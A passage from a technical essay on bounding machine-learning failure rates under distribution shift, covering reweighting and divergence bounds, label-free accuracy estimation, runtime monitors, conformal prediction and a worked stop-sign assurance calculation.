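Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the new photographs matched the originals less closely than they appeared to. Ten workers give only a rough measure of how clear a photograph is. Because the new pool contained more unclear photographs than ImageNet did, a new photograph that seven out of ten workers accepted was more likely to have reached that score by chance than an original with the same score. With 40 workers per image, acceptance averaged 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

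The correction explains most of the drop in accuracy, but the classifiers still got more of the new photographs wrong. Someone writing an operating envelope would probably not have thought to include the share of workers who accept an image's label.

### What can shift

The bounds available for a new site depend on what has changed there. Statisticians distinguish three cases:

- *Input shift*, or covariate shift, changes how often each input occurs, while the same input still leads to the same outcomes. A railway camera on a foggier line is an example.
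- *Outcome shift*, or label shift, changes how often each outcome occurs, while each outcome still produces the same mix of inputs. A hospital may have more sepsis, for instance, with the usual symptoms.
- *A changed relation*, often called concept shift, gives the same input a different outcome. If a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis, identical records get different labels.

Real shifts often mix these. They can also happen when no one has decided to use the system differently. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), which examines US Air Force systems, cites dirt on a sensor and an update to its software as examples.

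### Limits from the size of the shift

The total variation distance, *d*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that any event has in the tests and in use. A failure is one such event, so if the failure rate in the tests is *p*,

failure rate in use ≤ *p* + *d*

Suppose a railway camera misses 9 of 900 obstacles in clear air and 10 of 100 in fog (invented figures), and treat these rates as exact for now. Its test failure rate is 1.9%. On a second line, 40% of obstacles appear in fog instead of 10%, so *d* is 0.3 and the limit is 31.9%. The limit is this high because it allows for the camera missing every additional foggy obstacle. The formula is more useful for small shifts. If *d* is 0.01, the limit is only one percentage point above the test failure rate. The formula holds for all three kinds of shift as long as *d* accounts for outcomes as well as inputs.

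However, nobody can measure *d* for photographs directly. Two sets of photographs normally have no image in common, so comparing them image by image gives a distance of 1. The supplier can easily calculate *d* for a short list of conditions, such as clear air and fog, but must then assume that foggy scenes on the second line resemble those on the first and are equally hard for the camera.

A different limit applies when use concentrates on part of what the testers covered. If a group makes up a share *a* of the test distribution, its failures are a part of all failures, so *a* times the group's failure rate cannot exceed *p*. Therefore

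failure rate in the group ≤ *p*/*a*

If *p* is 1% and *a* is one tenth, the limit is 10%. For the same shift, *d* is 0.9, so the limit from total variation would be 91%.

The *p*/*a* limit holds for all groups of that size at once, including any that nobody has thought of. For example, 598 tests without a failure support an overall limit of 0.5% at 95% confidence, and therefore a limit of 5% for every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases. About 60 of those tests come from any particular tenth, and 60 tests of that group alone, without a failure, would also support a limit of about 5%. So when no tests fail, the tests needed to support a limit for one such group also support about the same limit for all of them. When some tests fail, the *p*/*a* limit is higher than the limit from one group's own tests, because it allows for all the failures falling in one group.

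The same argument applies when the mix of cases changes. If no kind of case is more than *k* times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most *kp*. Fog is four times as common on the second line, so the failure rate there is at most 7.6%.

### Reweighting the tests

A tester who knows the new mix of conditions can reweight the old results, as with the pictures of cats and dogs. Each case's weight is its condition's share in use divided by that condition's share in the tests. In the camera example, the weights are 0.67 for clear air and 4 for fog, so the 9 failures in clear air and 10 in fog give a weighted failure rate of (9 × 0.67 + 10 × 4) / 1,000, or 4.6%.

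A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size after reweighting is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

This gives an effective sample size of 500 for the 1,000 camera tests. The actual precision is lower, about that of 300 representative images, because most failures are among the heavily weighted foggy cases. For an upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, the tester can calculate an exact limit for each condition at 97.5% confidence, which gives 1.9% for clear air and 17.6% for fog, and weight the two by the new proportions. The combined limit is 8.2%, compared with about 2.8% on the original line.

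When the inputs don't fall into a short list of conditions, software can estimate the weights by comparing unlabelled inputs from testing with those from use. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that this approach, like most methods of its kind, assumes the relation between input and outcome stays the same.

For an outcome shift, the weights are ratios of outcome frequencies. These are usually unknown at a new site, but *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) cites techniques for inferring them from unlabelled inputs. In a simple version, suppose an alarm flags 60% of patients with sepsis and 4% of those without it. If it flags 6% of patients at a new hospital, the share with sepsis, *s*, must satisfy 0.6*s* + 0.04(1 − *s*) = 0.06, so *s* is about 3.6%.

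Error rates measured at one hospital can produce badly wrong estimates at another, as the 2026 sepsis study shows. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the model wrongly flagged about 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth in Cleveland and about 12% at Oregon Health & Science University in Portland. An analyst who applied the Cleveland rates to Portland's alerts would have inferred that about 20% of patients had sepsis, when the true share was 6.4%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each hospital had tuned the model and the thresholds differed, but an analyst without labels would have had no warning of the error.

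### Worst cases within a chosen distance

A supplier who doesn't know the new mix can choose a set of possible mixes and calculate the highest failure rate that any of them could produce. This is called a distributionally robust bound. The limits *p* + *d* and *kp* are both of this type and differ only in how they define the set.

Another version assumes the variance of the weights is at most ρ. The failure rate in use minus the rate in the tests equals the covariance between weight and failure, and a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. So the failure rate in use is at most *p* + √(ρ*p*(1 − *p*)). The table applies each limit to the camera on the foggier line, again treating the test rates as exact.

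| What the supplier knows about the new line | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance is at most 0.3 | *p* + *d* | 31.9% |
| Variance of the weights is at most 1 | *p* + √(ρ*p*(1 − *p*)) | 15.6% |
| No kind of case is more than 4 times as common | *kp* | 7.6% |
| 40% of obstacles appear in fog | Reweighted rate | 4.6% |

All four describe the same shift, and more detailed knowledge lowers the limit from 31.9% to 4.6%. The supplier can't determine from the test results how large a set to choose. Past differences between sites are a sensible guide if the next site is no more unusual than the earlier ones.

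### A bound with a term nobody can measure

Ben-David and colleagues proposed a bound in 2010 that became a standard starting point for theory about models that move between settings. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) gives it in this form:

error in use ≤ error in tests + ½*D* + β

The developer considers a class of models, such as all networks of a certain design. The term ½*D* is the largest change, from the tests to use, in how much any two models in the class disagree. Calculating it requires no labels. The term β is the lowest error that any one model in the class has in the tests and in use combined.

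The proof compares the developer's model with that best model. In use, the developer's model can be wrong only where the best model is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree in use at most ½*D* more often than in the tests, and in the tests they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and ½*D* gives the three terms.

Measuring β requires labels from use, which the developer lacks. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it "nonestimable". Suppose two hospitals have identical patient records but define sepsis differently, so that 10% of patients get different labels. The inputs are the same, so *D* is zero. Any model must be wrong about each of those patients in one hospital or the other, so β is at least 10 points. A model with a 5% error rate in the first hospital could have a 15% error rate in the second. The unlabelled records would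 look the same if the definitions agreed and β were zero. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes a version of the bound that replaces β with the disagreement between the two ways of labelling, but measuring that also requires labels from both places.

A more recent approach replaces β with an assumption about how adversarial the true labels can be. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) train a second model, the critic, to agree with the original on the test inputs and to disagree with it as often as possible on the inputs from use. They add the increase in disagreement to the test error to get a limit on the error in use. If the critic disagrees on 2% of test inputs and 14% of inputs from use, a model with a 5% test error gets a limit of 17%, before any allowance for sampling error. The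 limit is valid if the model's disagreement with the true labels increases by no more than its disagreement with the worst critic. This assumption is plausible, since the true labels aren't chosen to make a particular model fail, but it can't be checked without labels, which is why the bound is only "almost" provable.

The critic also has to be close to the worst one possible. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the smooth formula used to train it can produce a critic far from the worst, which makes the limit too low. A corrected formula produced a critic that disagreed more in almost 80% of the settings tested.

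### Estimating accuracy without labels

Many researchers have given up on a guaranteed limit and instead try to estimate a model's accuracy from its outputs on unlabelled inputs. The simplest method averages the model's confidence scores. For the Air Force's target-recognition program, this method would have estimated an accuracy of about 90%, but the program was right about 25% of the time.

Garg and colleagues improved on this with a threshold. If a model gets 5% of labelled test cases wrong, the analyst finds the confidence score that 5% of those cases fall below. If 12% of cases fall below that score once the model is in use, the estimated error rate is 12%. In their experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

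Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, propose FRAP, which blends the original model's predictions with those of a general-purpose image model and measures how closely the original predictions match the blend. They compared FRAP with older methods on 18 shifts in image classification. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true error rates, in percentage points.

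| Method | All 18 shifts | Easiest shift | Hardest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 13.8 | 3.7 | 23.6 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 2.0 | 22.1 |
| Confidence threshold | 8.5 | 2.5 | 19.5 |
| COTT, which also uses the mix of outcomes in training | 6.7 | 1.9 | 13.8 |
| FRAP | 6.5 | 2.1 | 12.4 |

FRAP was the most accurate method on 6 of the 18 shifts. Its worst result was on handwritten digits, where average confidence was the second most accurate method. On natural variants of ImageNet, which include the test set by Recht and colleagues, FRAP was off by 2.2 points and average confidence by 5.8. An analyst can't tell which method will suit a new shift without labels.

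Errors of 6 or 7 points are acceptable for noticing that accuracy has fallen from 90% to 60%, but too large for checking a 1% limit on failures. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows that methods based on average confidence tend to overestimate a detector's performance, which is the dangerous kind of error, and that the overestimate is closely related to how far the mix of the detector's answers has shifted.

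In medical imaging, some outcomes are also rare, and a single correction to all the confidence scores can hide poor results for the rare class. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) correct the scores separately for each class and combine several kinds of score. Across 6,572 test settings, their tool MOVAL cut the error in estimated performance by 43% in real-world classification and by more than half in segmentation, which marks out regions such as brain lesions. They focus on changes in image acquisition, such as a different scanner, and don't claim that the gains extend to cases where the relation between image and diagnosis changes.

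Researchers have had more success predicting which model will do best, or whether performance will rise or fall. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models for new hospitals without using labels. In the best case, the rank correlation with their true order was 0.943, which for six models means two neighbours had swapped places. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) tests medical classifiers on images altered to imitate a shift, and in one set of experiments it predicted the direction of the real change in performance in 83% of cases. These results fit the ImageNet experiment, in which every model's accuracy fell by more than ten points but the ranking barely changed. A buyer can therefore rely on old tests more for choosing between systems than for predicting how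 often the chosen one will fail.

### Same tests, different worlds

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in use without an assumption about the shift from test to use that determines how inputs relate to outcomes in use. This holds even if the analyst knows the test distribution completely and has unlimited unlabelled inputs from use.

In an invented example, a simple model flags every patient with a fever as having sepsis. In a test on 1,000 patients, 100 have sepsis, and 80 of those have a fever. Of the other 900, 90 have a fever. The model makes 110 errors (20 missed cases and 90 false alarms), an error rate of 11%. At a new hospital, 31% of patients have a fever, compared with 17% in the test, and nobody knows yet who has sepsis.

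| What has changed at the new hospital | Patients with sepsis | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| More patients have a fever, and a fever means what it did before | 16% | 18% |
| More patients have sepsis, with the usual symptoms | 30% | 13% |
| Flu has given a fever to more patients without sepsis | 10% | 25% |

All three explanations fit the test results and the new temperature readings exactly. Reweighting by input gives the correct answer under the first explanation, reweighting by outcome gives it under the second, and both are too optimistic under the third. The data don't even rule out a hospital where all the patients with a fever are free of sepsis and all the others have it. The model would always be wrong there, so without an assumption, the only valid upper limit on its error rate is 100%.

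The problem is worse for conditions with no tests at all. If testers tried a camera only in daylight, their results would be the same whether it works perfectly or detects nothing at night. The supplier can keep the bound valid by counting every night-time case as a failure, but any lower failure rate for the night has to come from outside the test data, such as from physics or experience with similar cameras.

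Outcomes from the new site can put a limit on the failure rate there, which unlabelled inputs can't do. If 59 randomly drawn local cases produce no failures, the rate is at most 5% at 95% confidence. This limit needs no assumption about how the new site differs from the old one, but someone must establish the correct answer in every case, which is slow for sepsis and slower for rare events. The limit also holds only while the site stays as it was when the tester drew the cases.

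## Detecting use outside the envelope and counting it in the bound

A bound from tests covers only use inside the operating envelope, and a system in service won't always stay there. For example, a driver might take a German car to France, a lens might fog up, or a road authority might introduce a new sign. A runtime monitor, a check that runs during operation, can flag some of these cases so that the system switches to a safer fallback. The supplier can then estimate how much out-of-envelope use will go undetected and add it to the failure rate in the bound.

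Monitors can check measured conditions such as position, weather and speed; compare an input with the training data; or estimate how uncertain the model is about a particular answer. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tried a monitor of each type on the task of finding the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft.

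### Conditions that sensors can measure

The simplest monitor compares sensor readings with the ranges in the written envelope. For the runway task, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, no more than 4° to either side and on a descent path of 2.2° to 3.8°, with further limits on roll, pitch and yaw. Satellite positioning and motion sensors can supply all these values, so the monitor needs only a few comparisons. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify such rules. The rules also help clean up data. Only 64% of the published training images for the task were inside the limits.

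The envelope also required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the images came with no weather data, so the monitor had to leave that condition out. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) works out measurable weather limits for a self-parking car. It starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traces it back to conditions that could cause it. Rain counts as heavy from 0.77 cm per hour, for example, and the worst of five fog levels begins when visibility drops below 60 m. During operation, a probabilistic model uses readings of these conditions to estimate how likely the object detector is to work and how uncertain that estimate is.

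Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also let software refine the limits using simulated drives. Read literally, one of the rules excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h, but another readmits some speeds above 56.64 km/h under the same light and fog limits. That makes little sense for a parking car, so an engineer should read such rules before anyone relies on them.

Sensors can also misidentify the conditions, which matters most when the conditions are rare. *CUBICS* keeps a separate record of successes and failures for each combination of weather and time of day. Its object detector found 65% of the people in a set of driving images overall, but only 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk, for which the method estimates a detection rate of 25%. If the weather sensor misclassified 1% of the 4,242 clear-daylight cases as fog at dawn or dusk, the formula in *CUBICS* would raise the estimate for the foggy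 cases from 25% to about 51%. The stated uncertainty would fall by more than half, because the record would contain about three times as many cases. *CUBICS* concludes from its evaluation that such mistakes mainly reduce the advantage of separate estimates without causing overconfidence, but that conclusion seems too mild for rare conditions.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Position and weather sensors would not detect an unfamiliar road sign. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give as examples a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for Europe and a European sign so rare that the model never learned it. An out-of-distribution detector is designed to flag such inputs because they differ from the training data.

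The detector in the runway study measures four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which is roughly how varied the pixel values are. It learns from the training images which values are common, and flags a new image if any of the four is at the extreme end of its range. Other detectors measure how far a new input is from the training data in a network's internal representation, or have a network compress and reconstruct the input and then measure how much the reconstruction differs from the original.

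An unfamiliar input isn't necessarily dangerous, because a model may handle it well. Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that treat the two as the same and use a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) adds that the whole system may stay safe even when one of its components makes a mistake. Conversely, a detector may miss a new object because it shares its shape or texture with a familiar one.

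High scores in detector research can also depend on information that nobody has in operation. One detector in the review by Hodge and colleagues recognised images close to the familiar ones with over 90% accuracy, but its developers had given it the names of the unfamiliar classes, which a car maker can't do for objects it hasn't thought of.

### Uncertainty about a single answer

A monitor can also use the model's own output, for instance by rejecting answers with low confidence scores. Such a filter lets wrong answers through when a model is overconfident, as the Air Force's program was. Split conformal prediction uses the same scores but doesn't need them to be calibrated. It replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. For a traffic-sign classifier, with invented numbers, it works as follows:

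1. *Set aside calibration cases.* The developer keeps 999 labelled images out of the training.
2. *Score them.* The score of an image is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct label, so a high score means that the model was far off.
3. *Find the threshold.* The developer chooses a permitted error share α, here 10%, and sorts the *n* scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 900th, and suppose its value is 0.7.
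4. *Build a set for each new image.* The set includes every label whose score would be at most 0.7, which means every label with a confidence of at least 0.3.
5. *Act on the set.* If it contains one label, the car uses that label. If it contains several or none, the monitor raises a warning.

An image with a confidence of 0.55 for "stop" and 0.35 for "no entry" gets both labels and therefore a warning.

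The correct label of a new image will be in its set with a probability of at least 90%. This follows if the new image and the 999 calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the 900 lowest, in which case the correct label passes the threshold. The guarantee holds for any model, but a poor model produces larger sets. Christensen and colleagues used the same reasoning to set the threshold for their data-derived envelopes.

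The 90% is an average over both operating conditions and possible calibration sets. If 10% of images are foggy, coverage could be 94% in clear weather and 54% in fog. With 999 calibration images, the coverage for one particular set will usually be between 88% and 92%. A developer who wants 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90% has to use roughly the 915th score instead of the 900th.

A user who acts only on single-label sets can also see a higher error rate than the guarantee suggests. Suppose the sets miss the correct label for 10% of images overall, 80% of images get a single label, and the larger sets always include the correct label. All the errors then fall on the single labels, and 12.5% of those are wrong.

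Exchangeability fails when the cases met in use are distributed differently from the calibration cases. If fog becomes four times as common, coverage in the example drops from 90% to 78%, and the monitor does not detect the drop. Split conformal prediction can flag difficult cases inside the envelope, but its guarantee, like the binomial bound, does not hold outside it.

Adaptive conformal prediction does not need the assumption because it adjusts the threshold during operation. In a common version, the software lowers its working value of α after each miss and raises it after each success. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers it by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes balance one miss. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches 10% regardless of the inputs. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution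 Scenarios* uses this method to get probabilistic guarantees for a safety monitor without assumptions about the inputs.

This is an advance for predictions that soon prove right or wrong, such as where a vehicle will be in two seconds. It helps less with stop signs, because a car that fails to detect one and drives past it receives no signal of the error. A long-run average also permits a run of misses just after conditions change, when the driver most needs the monitor.

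### What monitors caught in the runway test

Dario and colleagues ran their monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the model had not seen in training. For the third type, their monitor records the range of values that the model's last layer produces for correct detections and flags values outside that range. It doesn't use conformal prediction. The table gives results as percentages of all images. For comparison, the last column shows how many failures a monitor would have caught by rejecting the same number of images at random.

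| Monitor | Failures caught | Failures missed | Correct answers rejected | Failures caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Position and attitude | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Values inside the model | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three together | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together the monitors caught 48% of the failures, but they did so by rejecting 41% of all images, and the failure rate among the images they accepted fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The monitors' individual gains nearly add up to the combined gain, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement one another, but gains from random rejections would nearly add up too. Only the monitor that uses the model's internals did much better than chance.

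The position monitor should be judged less harshly, because it is meant to keep the system within the bound's conditions, whether or not the model would have failed outside them. Dario and colleagues themselves consider the share of rejected images too high for safety-critical use.

They then altered the images with brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The position monitor cannot react to such changes, so they tested only the other two. The results for the image-property monitor varied enormously:

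- With the lightest noise, it rejected 99.8% of the images, although the model was right on about two thirds of them.
- With medium frosted blur, the model failed on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught only about a sixth of those failures.

With the heaviest noise, the model failed on 81.6% of images, and the monitor of its internal values caught about one in 17 of those failures. The overall detection rate of either monitor depends on which disturbances occur and how often.

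### Adding it up for a stop sign

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, show how a bound can account for both monitoring and use outside the envelope. Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. The component fails dangerously when it overlooks a stop sign and gives no warning. The target is at most 0.002 such failures per stop sign, with 99.99% confidence.

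If the car never leaves the envelope, ordinary testing is enough. To support a bound of 0.002 on the miss rate, the binomial calculation requires fewer than 149 misses on 100,000 representative images with stop signs. This observed rate of about 0.0015 is lower than 0.002 because of the required confidence level.

Now let *q* be the share of stop signs that the car meets outside the envelope, and *p* the failure rate inside it. By the law of total probability, the overall failure rate is the rate inside times the share inside, plus the rate outside times the share outside. Nobody has representative tests from outside, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there:

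failure rate = (1 − *q*)*p* + *q*

They set *q* at 0.0005, or one stop sign in 2,000. The highest permitted value of *p* is then (0.002 − 0.0005)/0.9995, or about 0.0015.

Next they add a monitor that flags doubtful answers. If it catches a share *d* of the failures inside the envelope, only the remaining 1 − *d* count. In the example, the component misses about 200 signs in the test and the monitor catches 85 of those misses. That is 42.5%, but the lower limit at 99.99% confidence is about 30%. A position check catches a further share *g*, this time of the out-of-envelope use. Half of that use takes place outside Germany, and the check detects it 99% of the time. The other half, such as new sign designs, goes unnoticed, so *g* is 0.495. The full expression is

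failure rate = (1 − *q*)*p*(1 − *d*) + *q*(1 − *g*)

The last adjustment is for wrong labels, which can hide real failures from the test results. For example, the person labelling an image may overlook the same half-hidden sign as the model. In the worst case, every wrong label hides a failure, so the true failure rate inside the envelope is at most the rate in the test plus the share of wrong labels. Kläs and colleagues set that share at 0.001.

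| Added to the bound | Highest permitted failure rate in the test | Misses permitted in 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | Fewer than 149 |
| Out-of-envelope use of 0.0005 | (0.002 − 0.0005) / 0.9995 = 0.0015 | Fewer than 106 |
| Monitor that catches 30% of failures | 0.0015 / (0.9995 × 0.7) = 0.0021 | Fewer than 161 |
| Position check that catches 49.5% of out-of-envelope use | (0.002 − 0.00025) / (0.9995 × 0.7) = 0.0025 | Fewer than 192 |
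| Label errors of 0.001 | 0.0025 − 0.001 = 0.0015 | Fewer than 106 |

One wrong label in a thousand cancels the whole gain from the monitor and the position check. A supplier with this test set might therefore benefit more from a second round of labelling than from a better monitor.

The calculation treats every failure with a warning as harmless. After a warning, the car may slow down, switch to a simpler algorithm or ask the driver to take over, and each of these fallbacks can fail. If one in ten fails, *d* falls from 30% to 27%.

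The formula also needs a limit on false alarms. A monitor that flags every image has a *d* of 100% and meets any target for failures inside the envelope, but it makes the component useless. A supplier should therefore state, next to the bound, the share of cases that the system answers without a warning.

### Checking the calculation

The formula above subtracts the exact term, (1 − *q*)*pd*, for the failures that the monitor catches, because it can catch them only inside the envelope, where the car meets a share 1 − *q* of the signs. Kläs and colleagues subtract *pd* instead. In the example, this makes the paper's bound too low by about three failures in ten million stop signs, which changes none of the rounded figures.

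The difference matters when *q* is large. Suppose a delivery company's vans meet 10% of their stop signs abroad, a position check catches 99% of those cases, and a monitor catches 90% of failures at home. The paper's factor for *p*, 1 − *q* − *d*, is then zero, so the component would meet the target no matter how many tests it failed. With the exact factor, (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) = 0.09, the permitted failure rate is about 0.011.

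The testers measured the monitor's 30% catch rate on failures they could see, but also applied it to failures hidden by label errors. Kläs and colleagues note that images that are hard to label are often hard for the model. They may be hard for the monitor too. If it catches none of the hidden failures, the permitted rate in the last row of the table falls from 0.0015 to about 0.0011.

The combined bound has a guaranteed confidence of 99.98%, not the 99.99% that the paper gives, because it relies on both the limit on the component's failure rate and the limit on the monitor's detection rate. Each of these can be wrong once in 10,000 test campaigns. Calculating each limit at 99.995% would restore the combined confidence to 99.99%, and it only lowers the permitted number of misses under testing alone from 149 to about 146.

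It is often simpler to test the component and the monitor together and count only the misses that occur without a warning. The example has 200 − 85 = 115 such misses, which gives an upper limit of 0.0016. Multiplying the two separate limits gives 0.0026 × 0.7, or 0.0018. After adding 0.00025 for undetected out-of-envelope use, and leaving label errors aside, the limit from the joint count meets the target of 0.002, but the product of the separate limits does not. The developer has to fix the monitor's threshold before the test, as with any other part of the system.

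Separate limits also become hard to support as the component improves, because the monitor's detection rate can only be estimated from the component's failures, and a better component produces fewer of them. If the component had made 20 mistakes and the monitor had caught 8, the lower limit on the detection rate at 99.99% confidence would be about 8%.

### When more testing cannot help

Testing can lower the limit on *p*, but it has no effect on *q*(1 − *g*), the share of use that is outside the envelope and undetected. Once that share reaches the target, even a component that never fails inside the envelope misses the target. For the stop sign without a position check, this happens when one sign in 500 lies outside the envelope, and with the check, when about one in 250 does.

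The number of test images needed rises steeply as undetected out-of-envelope use approaches 0.0020, where no number is enough. At 0.0019, only 0.0001 remains for failures inside the envelope, so without a monitor for doubtful answers, the tester would need about 92,000 images without a single miss.

Undetected use outside the envelope becomes the dominant problem as targets get stricter. If a railway detector is allowed to miss a person only once in 100 million cases, such use has to be rarer than one case in 100 million. To show this at 95% confidence, by the rule of three, the railway would need records of about 300 million cases and would have to know that all of them were inside the envelope.

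Assuming that the component always fails outside the envelope is deliberately harsh. It would probably recognise most French stop signs, since they look much like German ones. But the supplier can count this in the bound only after testing in France, and may as well then include France in the envelope. The supplier could instead switch the component off at the border, or find more causes of out-of-envelope use that a sensor can reliably detect.

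### How far to trust the inputs

The calculation is sound once corrected, but two of its inputs have weak support. One is the share of out-of-envelope use, which comes partly from expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues give a hypothetical estimate based on records of where the cars have been, recorded images and how often traffic signs have changed. They concede that statistics alone usually can't supply the figure, and ask the experts to make their estimates pessimistic enough to meet the stated confidence level.

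For 99.99% confidence, an expert would have to give limits that are wrong only once in 10,000 times, and no one could check whether anyone is that reliable. If the experts' limits hold 95% of the time, the guaranteed confidence of the whole bound is slightly below 95%, however many images the testers use.

Field data can replace part of this judgement. *CUBICS* proposes running a component in shadow mode, where it processes real inputs without controlling the vehicle, and updating both the failure rate in each situation and the frequency of each situation. In the stop-sign example, if 18,417 randomly chosen encounters were all inside the envelope, they would support a *q* of at most 0.0005 at 99.99% confidence. A car maker with a fleet on the road could collect that many. The method can only count conditions that the records show, such as location or rain, so experts still have to estimate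 the frequency of conditions that nobody has thought to record.

The second weak input is the detection rate of learned out-of-distribution detectors, which Kläs and colleagues argue no one can justify. Developers can measure how often a detector raises a false alarm, because they have plenty of examples from inside the envelope. They can't measure how often it detects use outside the envelope, because the outside includes everything else and they have no representative sample of it. Comparing detectors on chosen data sets shows which one does better on those sets, but not its detection rate in real use. Kläs and colleagues recommend such detectors as a "last line of defense" and leave them out of the calculation. They accept the position check because its effect is easy to estimate.

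Newer work challenges parts of this view. Dario and colleagues report absolute detection rates, measured against the model's actual failures, but the rates for the same detector range from under 20% to nearly 100%, depending on the disturbance. On balance, this supports the argument of Kläs and colleagues. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* offers a guarantee on the monitor's predictions that doesn't depend on sorting inputs into familiar and unfamiliar ones. A supplier can use it where the outcome soon becomes known, but it doesn't provide the missing *g* for a stop sign. Hodge and colleagues see a larger role for detectors throughout development and operation, but they too want several kinds of monitor, and they warn that even 99% correct performance doesn't make a system safe.

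A supplier can still claim some credit for a learned detector by treating each named cause of out-of-envelope use separately, as Kläs and colleagues do with the border. Suppose a quarter of out-of-envelope use comes from a dirty lens, and tests with realistically dirty lenses show that the detector catches at least 80% of those cases. This adds 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 to *g*. Causes that nobody has named or tested add nothing. The result depends on how realistic the test dirt is and on the estimate that dirty lenses cause a quarter of out-of-envelope use. An outsider can examine both assumptions, unlike a general claim that the detector catches 80% of anything unusual.

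### Drift after deployment

The share of out-of-envelope use changes over time. In the stop-sign example, it rises as sign designs, buildings and vehicles change, and 0.0005 is its value at one moment. A bound that includes this share therefore holds only for a limited time. If a component has no monitor and its tests support a limit of 0.0012 on misses inside the envelope, the target of 0.002 leaves room for about 0.0008 of out-of-envelope use. If the share starts at 0.0005 and grows by 0.0001 a year (an invented rate), it reaches 0.0008 after three years and the bound expires.

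Operators can watch for such drift by looking at many inputs together rather than one at a time. Hodge and colleagues distinguish sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse where a robot works, from slow ones, such as plants growing around a farm robot. The tools they review include control charts, which factories have long used to separate ordinary variation from a real change. If a detector normally flags 1% of images, then 10,000 independent images should produce about 100 flags, and almost always between 70 and 130. A month with 180 flags calls for an investigation, even though nobody can say which flagged images are truly unfamiliar.

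A control chart on inputs doesn't show whether failures have become more common. To find out, the operator needs labelled cases from current use, and many of them if failures are rare. Suppose the miss rate doubles from 0.0015 to 0.003 and the operator labels 1,000 random images a month. The expected number of misses per month rises only from 1.5 to 3. The operator would need about eleven months of samples for a test with a 5% risk of false alarm and a 95% chance of detecting the doubling.

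*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), a NIST report, suggests that many organisations are far from monitoring at this level. It draws on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and reported a lack of good data with known correct answers. In live use, such answers often come late, are expensive or never become available. Participants also wanted agreed performance baselines, and thresholds for how far performance can depart from them before triggering a review. Some said it was unclear what to do after a monitor detects an anomaly.

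Rao and colleagues focus on generative AI and list problems without prescribing a method. A complete bound makes several of these problems easier to solve, because it provides a baseline (the tested failure rate) and a threshold (the room left for out-of-envelope use). If fleet records show that one stop sign in 1,000 now lies outside the envelope, the component with room for 0.0008 no longer meets its target, even if nobody has reported a missed sign. The operator then has to restrict its use, or the supplier has to test it under the new conditions and issue a new bound.

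## Whether stated limits change how far people rely on a system

A bound protects users only if they rely on the system where the bound holds and stop relying on it elsewhere. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two ways people get this wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, for example by failing to monitor it. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped.

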